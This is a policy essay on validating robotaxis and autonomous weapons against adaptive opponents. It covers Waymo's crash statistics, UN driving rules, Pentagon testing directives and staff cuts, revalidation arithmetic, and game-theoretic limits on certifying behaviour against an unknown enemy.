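Even a perfect score would not show how the same people would respond to a car that drives differently. A car company can find out by putting the new car on the road with a safety driver and recording again.

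### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a human driver. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million such miles in five areas. Waymo (2026) reports that they had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places, 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, and 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

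The comparison depends on an estimate of how often people would have crashed over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how the company made this estimate when its total had reached 56.7 million miles. They sorted past crashes into eleven types and compared the rates with human crash rates based on state mileage and police-reported crashes.

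Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of about 50. Because three is a small count, its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anything from about 82 to 99 per cent, even if the human figure is exact. Any reduction in that range would be a large improvement. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because it covers 220 million miles, fewer than the 275 million without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

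Waymo produced these results itself, but it also publishes data so that others can reproduce them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often the competitors' cars crash.

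Crash rates also miss failures that don't cause a crash. The Verge Today reports that in early March a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. An average over 220 million miles can hide a failure that affects many cars at once.

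The record also doesn't show which methods were responsible for it. Waymo calls the record "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its software is ready for the road.

### People who exploit a robotaxi's caution

The road user most like an adversary is someone who has learned that an automated vehicle will always stop. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

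Pedestrians can exploit the same caution without any equipment. Suppose that a pedestrian loses 1 point by waiting and 10,000 by being hit. If one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, a pedestrian who steps out loses 10 points on average, so it is better to wait. If only one robotaxi in 100,000 would fail to stop, the average loss falls to 0.1 points, and it is better to step out. If people stepped out more than 100 times as often in front of robotaxis, the robotaxis would hit more of them than human drivers do, even though each attempt would be 100 times less likely to end in a collision.

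A robotaxi company can cope with people who try to trick its cars more easily than an army can cope with an enemy. These people usually want to cross the road or make a point, and the car can keep everyone fairly safe by stopping. Its cameras also record the trick the first time someone tries it, and the city can send the police.

### What the UN regulation accepts as proof

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Gardner (2026). The rules are two similar texts under separate treaties, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. No. 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to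 enter into force within about a month.

The rules require an automated car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, fit a data recorder and report incidents once the cars are in use. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on these measures than on pass/fail tests.

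*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, found no quantitative performance requirements in it. Under one clause, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which is close to the aim of RSS. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes clauses that require manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide that their tests covered enough conditions. Under these clauses, the manufacturer proposes a target and the assessor judges whether it is reasonable. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing them.

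Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, argued that comparing an automated vehicle with a hypothetical careful driver requires objective criteria, and that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The same objections could apply to "sufficient confidence" in Directive 3000.09. But a road regulator can later compare a car's crash rate with that of real drivers, while the Pentagon has no equivalent check before a war.

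Regulators are still working out the details. In September 2026 they set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If one company's car is fooled by the man with the mirror, its competitors could then add that scenario to their tests. In October, Japan raised concerns about cars driven entirely by a single AI model, because investigators may be unable to determine why such a car crashed.

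### How far the methods transfer to weapons

The road methods transfer best to encounters with people who are not the enemy. A driverless army lorry meets ordinary traffic on its way to the front, and its developer can use RSS and simulated road users much as a car company would. Rival navies' patrol boats also follow common rules for avoiding collisions in peacetime, and neither side usually wants a crash. Weapons developers could, with little effort, adopt the road developers' practice of writing down what they assume about others.

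An enemy can exploit shared rules against the side that follows them. For example, an enemy who knows the formula for a safe following distance can use it to make a vehicle brake, much as a dinghy could hold the patrol boat in place.

A weapons developer learns less from a large number of encounters than a car company does. Drivers make decisions separately, so a few odd ones among ten thousand hardly affect the average, but ten thousand enemy drones that run the same program count as a single opponent. Human reaction times and car brakes also change much more slowly than software, so traffic recorded in 2023 is still useful in 2026.

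Near misses on the road can also reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. In October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. A car company can watch for such warning signs every day, but if an enemy's system has a wartime reserve mode, a lack of near misses in peacetime is weak evidence of safety.

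Waymo could also expand in stages, from one million miles driven to 220 million, so an early fault could harm relatively few people. It could also keep its cars out of places and weather they weren't ready for. An army can't choose where the enemy attacks. It could still send ten drones to the front to gather data before it sends a thousand, but the enemy could study the ten as well.

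## Revalidating weapons when both sides keep changing software

A car company can test each software update in much the same traffic as the last one. When an army updates a drone, however, the enemy may have changed its own drones since the previous tests. The army then has to revalidate, which means repeating validation after a change on either side, and the enemy may change its drones again before the army finishes.

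### What a change makes out of date

Consider a gun that shoots down drones. Before it entered service, engineers ran its regression tests, a stored set they repeat after every software change to check that old functions still work. They also tested how it interacted with friendly systems and with imitation enemy drones built from a threat model.

When the developer updates the gun's software, the old regression results describe code that is no longer in use. Engineers can often repeat those tests overnight, but replacing the interaction results takes longer. Passing the regression tests doesn't show that the old interaction results still hold. If the update makes the gun fire half a second sooner, the gun could pass every test of its own functions and still hit a friendly drone that used to have time to get out of the way.

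When the enemy updates its drones, the gun's code doesn't change, so the regression results remain correct. But the threat model may now be wrong, and so may every interaction result that depends on it. Rerunning the tests wouldn't reveal this, because the imitation drones would still behave as the enemy's drones did before the update.

The workload grows quickly even among friendly systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If each system gets an update every 28 days, and testers recheck a pair whenever either member changes, they run 90 pair tests every 28 days, or about three a day.

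### How often a validation is current

Suppose the opponent changes its software every *A* days. Analysts need *D* days to notice the change and describe it well enough to imitate, and testers need *V* days to validate the weapon against the new imitation. After each change, the weapon goes *D* + *V* days without a current validation, then has one until the next change. The share of the time for which it has one is

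share = 1 − (*D* + *V*)/*A*

If *A* is 28 days, *D* is 7 and *V* is 10, the weapon lacks a current validation for 17 days out of every 28, so the share of time with a current validation is 39 per cent. If *D* + *V* equals or exceeds *A*, the share is zero, because the opponent has always replaced the tested version by the time testers finish.

This assumes the weapon passes. If it fails and engineers need five days to write a fix before validation can start, the share drops to 21 per cent.

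Real opponents don't change on a fixed schedule. If changes arrive at random, with an average of *A* days between them, the share becomes

share = *e*^(−(*D* + *V*)/*A*)

The same figures give 54 per cent. Long gaps between changes raise the average, but the army can't tell whether it is in one of those gaps or the opponent has just made an unnoticed change.

Seven days may be barely enough to notice a change. Suppose a unit fires about 20 times a week and normally hits 60 per cent of its targets, or 12. If it hits only six, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because chance alone would produce six or fewer hits in less than 1 per cent of weeks. Ten units that pooled their results could notice the same fall within a day. Detection takes longer if crews stop using a weapon that disappoints them, as Ukrainian gunners did with Excalibur, because there are then fewer results to count. In peacetime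 *D* has no upper limit, since an opponent can keep a change hidden until war begins.

### Update cycles in Ukraine

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American think tank CNA, concluded that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, put the usual cycle at a few months and sometimes a few weeks. With 17 days for detection and validation, Bendett's range gives very different answers:

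| Average time between opponent's changes | Share with regular changes | Share with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0% | 30% |
| 28 days | 39% | 54% |
| 90 days | 81% | 83% |

These estimates describe two whole industries, so a particular drone may change more slowly. But a weapon usually faces several enemy systems. If there are six and each changes every 90 days, the weapon faces a new change every 15 days on average.

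Ukraine shortens its own cycle by testing equipment at the front. Operators report problems to the manufacturers, who redesign the equipment and send it back into use, according to the Kyiv Independent. Operators see failures as they happen and try out the new version in combat, which removes most of the separate validation period but exposes them to the risk of an untested version. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap drone whose pilot picks the target, but harder to justify for a weapon that selects targets itself.

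An opponent's system can also change suddenly for reasons outside the opponent's control. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that the block was already weakening Russian strikes on distant supply routes. Russia was looking for alternatives and had been adopting mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's messages. Ukrainian developers knew exactly when their model of a Starlink-guided drone went out of date, but they still had to learn what Russia would use instead.

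In another 2026 assessment, *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones. It expected the resulting change in the fighting to last until Russian innovation caught up.

Physical imitations can take far longer than 17 days to obtain. The US Air Force was still looking for a representative Shahed target almost three years after Ukraine recovered its first Shahed wreck. If a test requires such a target, testers may never be able to validate the weapon against the enemy's current system, and can only report which older version it has faced.

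### What triggers a new review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those in the earlier approval.

The directive doesn't define a substantial difference. A hundred small updates could each seem minor and together produce a very different weapon. But the directive requires a comparison with the version that officials approved, so a careful reviewer would measure all hundred changes together, not just the latest.

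A larger gap arises when only the enemy changes. The trigger covers modified weapons, so it doesn't clearly apply to an unmodified weapon that faces a new countermeasure. A separate clause requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests. But those tests are meant to give confidence that the weapon will still avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties. Officials could read that clause as covering jamming, but applying it to a weapon that has only begun to miss its targets would be a strained reading.

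The retesting rules have a similar weakness. When software changes after a weapon's initial operational tests, engineers must check that the changes haven't degraded critical safety features and look for new operating states. They may also have to repeat operational tests of the whole system if an update alters its "state transition matrix", which records how the weapon can move between states, such as from searching to tracking or from tracking to attacking. But a retrained neural network could leave this matrix unchanged and still make a drone attack objects it used to ignore.

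Many counter-drone guns don't need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only equipment, such as incoming drones.

### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems, including sensors that fire nothing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites, and requires approvers to treat delay as an operational risk. The fullest public summary comes from ExecutiveGov:

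- If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, use or test result, approvers must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while longer-term paperwork continues.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
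- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

Reusing a safety review makes sense when the hazard doesn't depend on the enemy. If the Navy has shown that a launcher's battery won't catch fire, the Army learns little by testing the same battery. Results against enemy drones are harder to reuse, because two bases may face drones that look identical but run different software. Approvers would have to decide whether those drones are the "same threat", which is hard to judge from appearance.

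Time-limited approvals could help with revalidation if officials set the limit according to how often the opponent updates its software. When an approval lapses after 28 days, someone has to ask whether the evidence still applies. A three-year approval, as in the bill that Coons and Reed drafted, could outlast dozens of enemy updates.

The memo's incentives mostly favour approval. Approvers have to explain a refusal, but neither account mentions a similar duty to explain an approval that later goes wrong. A corrected copy dated 5 November kept the emphasis on speed. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the corrections concerned who handles legal reviews, and officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

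### Project Agincourt's tests in exercises and combat

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said Ukraine's lesson is that an army needs a system built to adapt, not that "one type of drone wins wars." Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which autonomous systems to expand.

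The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote on 19 October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Their letter gives no start date for operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Combat is the only test that includes the real opponent, so it is sensible to use it as evidence. But a competition can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that each have a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and each drone makes ten attacks. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one drone hits eight or more times. A buyer might think that drone hits 80 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the rest. Testing the winner again on new attacks would correct the error, if the enemy hadn't changed in the meantime.

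The directive requires senior approval before fielding, which it defines as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". A combat trial is both a test and an operational use, so the definition leaves unclear whether it needs this approval. Treating it as fielding is safer, because the weapon can kill the wrong people even if officials call the mission a test.

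The people who field these systems may also judge them, as with the command that the Senate proposed. National Law Review names Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare as the one organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's main independent check on such results is DOT&E. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

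GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines the effects of staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Defense One's earlier *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. The two starting figures may count different groups of staff.

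The office also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. If no programmes were added, 83 remained, or about 2.8 for each civilian post, compared with 1.6 for each filled post before the cuts.

DOT&E staff told the GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, where countermeasures change especially fast. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* adds that Hegseth's order ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled such gaps.

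The evidence of harm is still indirect. Staff who have lost colleagues may overstate the consequences, and the GAO's published summary doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. The military services still run their own tests.

For autonomous weapons, though, the cuts affect revalidation directly. The directive makes DOT&E responsible for deciding what data to collect after the initial operational tests and which new operating states need more testing. It also gives the office a role in monitoring the environment for changes. An office with fewer electronic warfare specialists is less likely to notice that a new jammer has invalidated an old test result.

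### Speed as protection and as risk

The argument for testing updates quickly is that continuing to use the old software is dangerous too. Suppose the enemy changes its software every 28 days and the army takes seven days to detect each change. After each change, the weapon hits only 10 per cent of its targets until an update raises that to 60 per cent. Suppose also that 2 per cent of updates reach the troops with a serious fault after ten days of tests, and 10 per cent do after three days. If a weapon with a faulty update hits nothing, shortening the tests from ten days to three raises the average hit rate from 29 to 38 per cent.

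Now suppose the fault makes the weapon attack friendly troops. At 13 updates a year, the longer tests let through about one faulty update every four years, and the shorter ones let through more than one a year. Few commanders would accept the higher rate in exchange for nine points of accuracy. The case for shorter tests is therefore much weaker when a fault could kill the wrong people than when it would only make the weapon miss.

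The enemy's reaction could also cancel the gain. Cutting validation from ten days to three raises the share of time that a weapon's validation is current from 39 to 64 per cent. If the faster updates prompt the enemy to change every 14 days instead of every 28, the share falls to 29 per cent, below the original 39.

Critics of the cuts worry more about who does the testing than about a few days of it. A company that has just written a fix will naturally test the problem it set out to solve, and the unit waiting for the fix wants it quickly. An independent tester is more likely to check what else the fix changed. The Pentagon could speed up testing and keep these specialists by automating routine tests. Cutting specialists may create a queue, and the remaining staff at DOT&E already had more work than they could handle, according to the GAO.

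Pentagon policy could also do more to make the tests themselves faster. Oakley (2026), in *Weapon Systems Testing*, reports that the department's rules for urgent purchases and software include some elements of early and repeated testing. Its rules for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes, largely lack these elements, although those two routes account for most weapons acquisition spending.

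### Approving a range of changes

Officials could approve a range of settings in advance, so that operators can change them without a new review. Ukrainian control-link software already makes this technically possible. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes drone radios that diagnose jamming as it happens, switch channels automatically and let operators reconfigure frequencies. If testers have checked every permitted channel, switching between them needs no new approval. However, the enemy may learn the range, and GIS Reports notes that because the radios hop between frequencies predictably, an enemy could in theory send them false signals.

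Some ranges of settings are easy to test because a test at one end covers the rest. Suppose a drone attacks any object that its network scores above a threshold, which operators may set anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. In a given image, the drone would attack everything at 0.6 that it would attack at a higher threshold. So if it attacks no friendly vehicles in a set of test images at 0.6, it will attack none in those images at higher thresholds. This doesn't hold for a whole flight, because a drone that ignores a decoy at a higher threshold flies on and may meet a friendly vehicle it would otherwise not have reached.

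Electronic warfare has an older version of the same idea. A radar warning receiver compares the signals it picks up with a threat library, a stored list of known radars. The US armed forces update these libraries as enemy signals change, often without rewriting the receiver's main software. Specialists add the new signal and check that the entry doesn't also match a friendly or civilian radar.

Retraining a neural network is riskier than adding an entry to a list. Training it to recognise a new decoy can alter weights throughout the network, so it may get worse at identifying objects it could already recognise. The reprogramming tests that the directive requires show how quickly engineers can make such a change, but engineers still need to check what else the change affected.

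### Automated tests and AI-written code

A regression suite can do much of that checking. A computer that simulates one engagement per second can rerun 10,000 old ones in under three hours. Engineers should compare the results case by case, because a total can hide new failures. If an update raises successes from 900 to 930 in 1,000 engagements, it may have fixed 70 failures and caused 40 new ones, all of which could involve friendly aircraft.

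The test suite contains only opponents that someone has already imitated, and developers who see its results after every update may gradually tune the weapon to pass it. Hiding some tests from developers reduces this tuning. Testers can add new enemy tactics to the suite, but only after the enemy has used them or a tester has thought of them.

AI can shorten the time needed to write a fix. If it cuts this from five days to one, the share in the earlier example rises from 21 to 36 per cent, and testing then makes up a larger part of the delay. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

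Development teams must also record which AI models they used to write or test the software. The record could reveal a weak test, because a model that wrote both a fix and its tests may have misunderstood the requirement in both, and the software would still pass. The record would also help engineers find other weapons with code from a model that later proved unreliable.

### Releasing an update in stages

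An army can stage the release of an update by sending it to a few units first. If ten drones each fly ten missions with the new software, a fault that appears on average once in 50 missions has an 87 per cent chance of showing up at least once. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 missions, the chance is under 10 per cent. Staged release is therefore likely to catch common faults before they reach the whole fleet, but it will usually miss rare ones.

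Updating only half the fleet at first also helps separate a bad update from a change by the enemy. If the whole fleet updates on Monday and the hit rate falls by Friday, either could be responsible. Units that keep the old software and fight in similar conditions show how the fleet would have performed without the update. If the hit rate falls in both halves, the enemy has probably changed something, but a fall only in the updated half suggests that the update is bad or that the enemy has already found a weakness in it.

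This delays the update for the units that wait, which keep fighting with the old version. The enemy may also capture one of the first updated drones and start preparing a countermeasure before most of the fleet has the new software. Commanders can shorten the trial, but then they have fewer missions in which to find a fault. They should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall, though the enemy may have learned to beat it by the time they need it.

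## What a certificate can say about an unknown opponent

Before an updated weapon goes even to the first few units, an official has to sign a statement that it is fit for use. Commanders would most like that statement to predict how the weapon will perform against the enemy's system. Nobody can honestly sign such a prediction, but a certifier could truthfully sign weaker statements:

| Kind of certificate | Example |
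|---|---|
| Failure rate | Against this imitation drone, the gun fails less than 1 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. |
| Guarantee under assumptions | If no other boat exceeds 15 metres per second and the radar and brakes work as measured, the patrol boat will stop before one comes within 50 metres. |
| Guaranteed minimum | Whichever of two listed countermeasures the enemy uses, the missiles will hit at least 55 per cent of the time on average. |
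| Limit on own actions | The gun will fire at no more than 20 objects without an operator's approval. |

None of these requires the certifier to know the enemy's software. What mathematicians have proved about prediction helps explain why a certifier should settle for them.

### Predicting what a program will do

Even if the certifier obtained the enemy's code, Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, would limit what anyone could conclude from it. The theorem concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

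No checking program can determine, for all software, whether it will ever order a weapon to fire. If such a checker existed, it could also determine whether a program finishes or runs forever. For any program P that contains no firing command, a programmer could write a new program that runs P to the end and then fires. The new program would fire exactly when P finishes, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

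*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses this kind of argument against confident claims about ethical weapons. In its example, an engineer who may be a saboteur installs software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must decide whether the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working. No algorithm can decide this correctly for all possible software, even if the engineer truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly. The same limit applies to a defence ministry checking all the software in its weapons for sabotage by a foreign supplier.

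Englert and colleagues accept that, despite this result, checkers can settle some cases. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program but doesn't rule out a correct answer about a particular one. The theorem also doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program is built. A developer can therefore write a weapon's software in a restricted form that engineers know how to check, although Fox shows that some properties of a program's construction are undecidable.

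A drone's computer also has finite memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but a single megabyte of memory has more than 10^2,400,000 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

Rice's theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on certifying one's own weapon. The main obstacle to predicting the enemy's weapon is usually that the certifier has no code to check, not the theorem.

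### Predicting an opponent who predicts back

An army without the enemy's code can still watch what the enemy does and try to learn from it. Game theorists have studied whether this works when both sides are learning, often using matching pennies. In that game, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A missile attack is similar, because the defender wants a countermeasure that matches the missile's guidance and the attacker wants a mismatch.

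No method of prediction works against every possible opponent. Suppose an army's software forecasts the enemy's next move, left or right, from all the moves so far. An enemy could go left whenever the software gives left a chance of 50 per cent or less, and right otherwise. The forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points every time. The real enemy may be nothing like this, but the army can't rule out such an enemy by choosing a better forecasting method.

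Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, studied players who each choose the best strategy given their beliefs about the other. He proved that if those beliefs meet a diversity condition, each player in many games will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. For example, suppose two armies can each learn to predict any opponent whose tactics are simple enough. To make full use of its predictions, each army needs more complicated tactics, which the other has not prepared for.

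The theorem applies to two players who repeat a game forever, care less about later rounds than earlier ones, and have no action that is always at least as good as the others. In some games they must also be very impatient, but in matching pennies the result holds however patient they are. Nachbar claims only that players' caution about what they believe cannot rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely.

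*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, reaches a stronger conclusion for players who don't know each other's preferences. In their example, A and B play matching pennies for prizes such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If A predicts that B will probably show tails, A has a definite best reply. If B predicts well, B foresees that reply and changes its own choice, which makes A's prediction wrong.

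The players could escape this loop if one of them chose at random, since the other could then correctly predict the odds. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. If the players' preferences are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young prove that at least one player will therefore never learn to predict the other, however far ahead the players think and whatever learning method they use.

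The proof assumes perfectly rational players who learn only from each other's actions in an endless game. It covers games that are close to zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in which any stable outcome requires both sides to choose randomly among all their options. Real armies are less rational, and they can also learn from captured software or spies. An outside observer may also find stable averages, though an analyst who knows that the enemy drops flares in about 60 per cent of encounters over a year might still not know what it will do in the next one.

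Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that rational players can learn to predict each other in many coordination games, where both gain by fitting their actions together. Learning to predict the other player remains difficult in games like matching pennies. Two rival patrols trying to avoid a collision are playing something like a coordination game, but once they start to fight, each gains by doing what the other doesn't expect, as in matching pennies.

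### Failure rates and conditional guarantees

Testers can measure a failure rate against an imitation opponent without predicting how the real one will behave, because they control the imitation. The certificate is more useful if it gives the version of the imitation and the date of the intelligence behind it. If the imitation dates from March and a commander has seen enemy drones fly lower since June, the commander knows to trust the figure less. The commander couldn't judge this from a certificate that said only "99 per cent reliable".

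A guarantee under assumptions covers every opponent within the stated limits, so its usefulness depends partly on whether troops can tell when an opponent exceeds those limits. A patrol boat's crew may notice a vessel moving faster than the certificate allows for. They are much less likely to notice that a jammer has shifted their radar picture by 60 metres, because they would use the same radar to check.

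### A guaranteed minimum

An army may be able to limit what an opponent can do to it even if it cannot predict that opponent. Nachbar notes that a player can often avoid doing badly by choosing at random, though this is different from doing as well as possible.

Suppose an army's missiles can use either radar or infrared guidance, and the target can either jam radar or drop flares, which are burning decoys that attract infrared seekers. The chances of a hit are:

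| Missile's guidance | Target jams radar | Target drops flares |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 20% | 80% |
| Infrared | 90% | 30% |

If the army always uses radar, the enemy can learn to jam it and hold the hit rate to 20 per cent. If it always uses infrared, flares hold the rate to 30 per cent. Now let *p* be the share of missiles that use radar, chosen at random. The hit rates are

against jamming: 0.2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.7*p*

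against flares: 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

Using more radar missiles raises the success rate against flares but lowers it against jamming. The lower of the two rates is highest at *p* = 0.5, where both are 55 per cent. As with the fleet split between two radio channels, the enemy gains nothing by learning the mix.

The 55 per cent is an average, so a single salvo can do much worse. If guidance is chosen independently for each of ten missiles, there is about a one-in-ten chance that three or fewer will hit. The guarantee also means accepting a lower hit rate against a predictable enemy. If the enemy always drops flares, radar alone would hit 80 per cent of the time. A commander who believes the enemy has settled into this habit will be tempted to switch entirely to radar, which would give up the guarantee.

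The table also assumes that the target can use only one countermeasure at a time and must choose it without knowing which guidance the missile uses. If the target can jam and drop flares together without either interfering with the other, radar missiles hit 20 per cent of the time and infrared ones 30 per cent, so the even mix hits only 25 per cent. The result is the same if the target can tell which guidance a missile uses before it responds. That is a realistic danger, because a missile that carries its own radar transmits a signal that the target may detect.

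The figures in the table can also be wrong. If real flares are better than the imitation ones used in trials and cut infrared's hit rate from 30 to 10 per cent, the even mix guarantees a hit rate of only 45 per cent. The army could restore the guarantee to 50 per cent by using radar for four missiles in seven, but only after learning that the real flares were better.

A new countermeasure could do far more damage. If it cut the hit rate of both radar and infrared guidance to 10 per cent, every mix would hit 10 per cent of the time and the 55 per cent guarantee would no longer hold. The even mix keeps its guarantee as long as the radar and infrared hit rates against the new countermeasure average at least 55 per cent, so the guarantee would survive one that cut radar to 25 per cent but left infrared at 90. Testers can check this for each countermeasure they think of, but the certificate can't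 cover any others.

### Why limiting one's own losses doesn't limit escalation

The missile example counts only hits, so it treats one side's gain as an equal loss for the other. In such a zero-sum game, a limit on one's own losses also limits the opponent's gains. War is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose, and so can civilians who belong to neither.

Suppose software defending a border post can fire at 40 approaching drones early or wait until they come closer. If the drones are attacking, the post loses at most two vehicles when the software fires early and at most six when it waits. If they are only taking photographs, the post loses nothing either way. Software designed to limit the post's losses would therefore fire early, because the maximum loss is lower. But if the drones are only taking photographs, firing early destroys a fleet that was not attacking and gives its owner a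 reason to retaliate. A certificate that the post will lose no more than two vehicles would still be true for that encounter.

A state may also retaliate because it misunderstands a machine's behaviour and assumes the worst. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an essay on the ethics of preparing for war, warns that an adversary may not know whether that behaviour reflects what the machine's commanders intended.

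Leaders can also misjudge what they will want a weapon to do. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders had decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but they changed their minds when it happened. A machine programmed with the original decision would have attacked, as certified.

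### Limits on the weapon's own actions

An official can limit a weapon's contribution to such a crisis without predicting the enemy's behaviour. The software could require an operator's approval after the border post's gun has engaged 20 objects, limit its fire to within two kilometres, or let it operate by itself for only 30 minutes.

A developer can enforce the cap of 20 with a simple runtime monitor, a counter between the gun's main software and its trigger. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the counter would block a twenty-first engagement, so nobody has to work out whether the main software would ever order one.

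A cap on one side can stop some runaway loops. If the bookseller who undercut its competitor had capped its price at $200, the competitor's price would have stopped at about $254 instead of passing $23 million. In the border example with runaway drone numbers, a cap of 30 on country A's drones would hold country B's response to 39, because B responds with 1.3 drones for each of A's.

But A controls only its own 30 drones. If B's software launches 100 drones whenever it sees 20, A's cap of 30 is too high to prevent that launch, though a cap of 15 would prevent it. B might also launch drones for reasons unrelated to A. The certifier can truthfully certify that A will launch no more than 30 drones, but not that the crisis will stay small.

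The cap also has to cover the whole force. Fifty guns limited to 20 engagements each could still attack 1,000 objects, and if they run the same faulty software, they might all attack the wrong ones.

An enemy that knows the gun's limits can plan around them. It could send 20 cheap decoys to use up the gun's limit of 20 targets, then launch the real attack. It could keep its spotter drones just outside the two-kilometre boundary, or wait for the 30 minutes to run out. Raising the target limit to 60 would force the enemy to use three times as many decoys, but it would also let a faulty gun attack three times as many wrong targets before anyone intervened.

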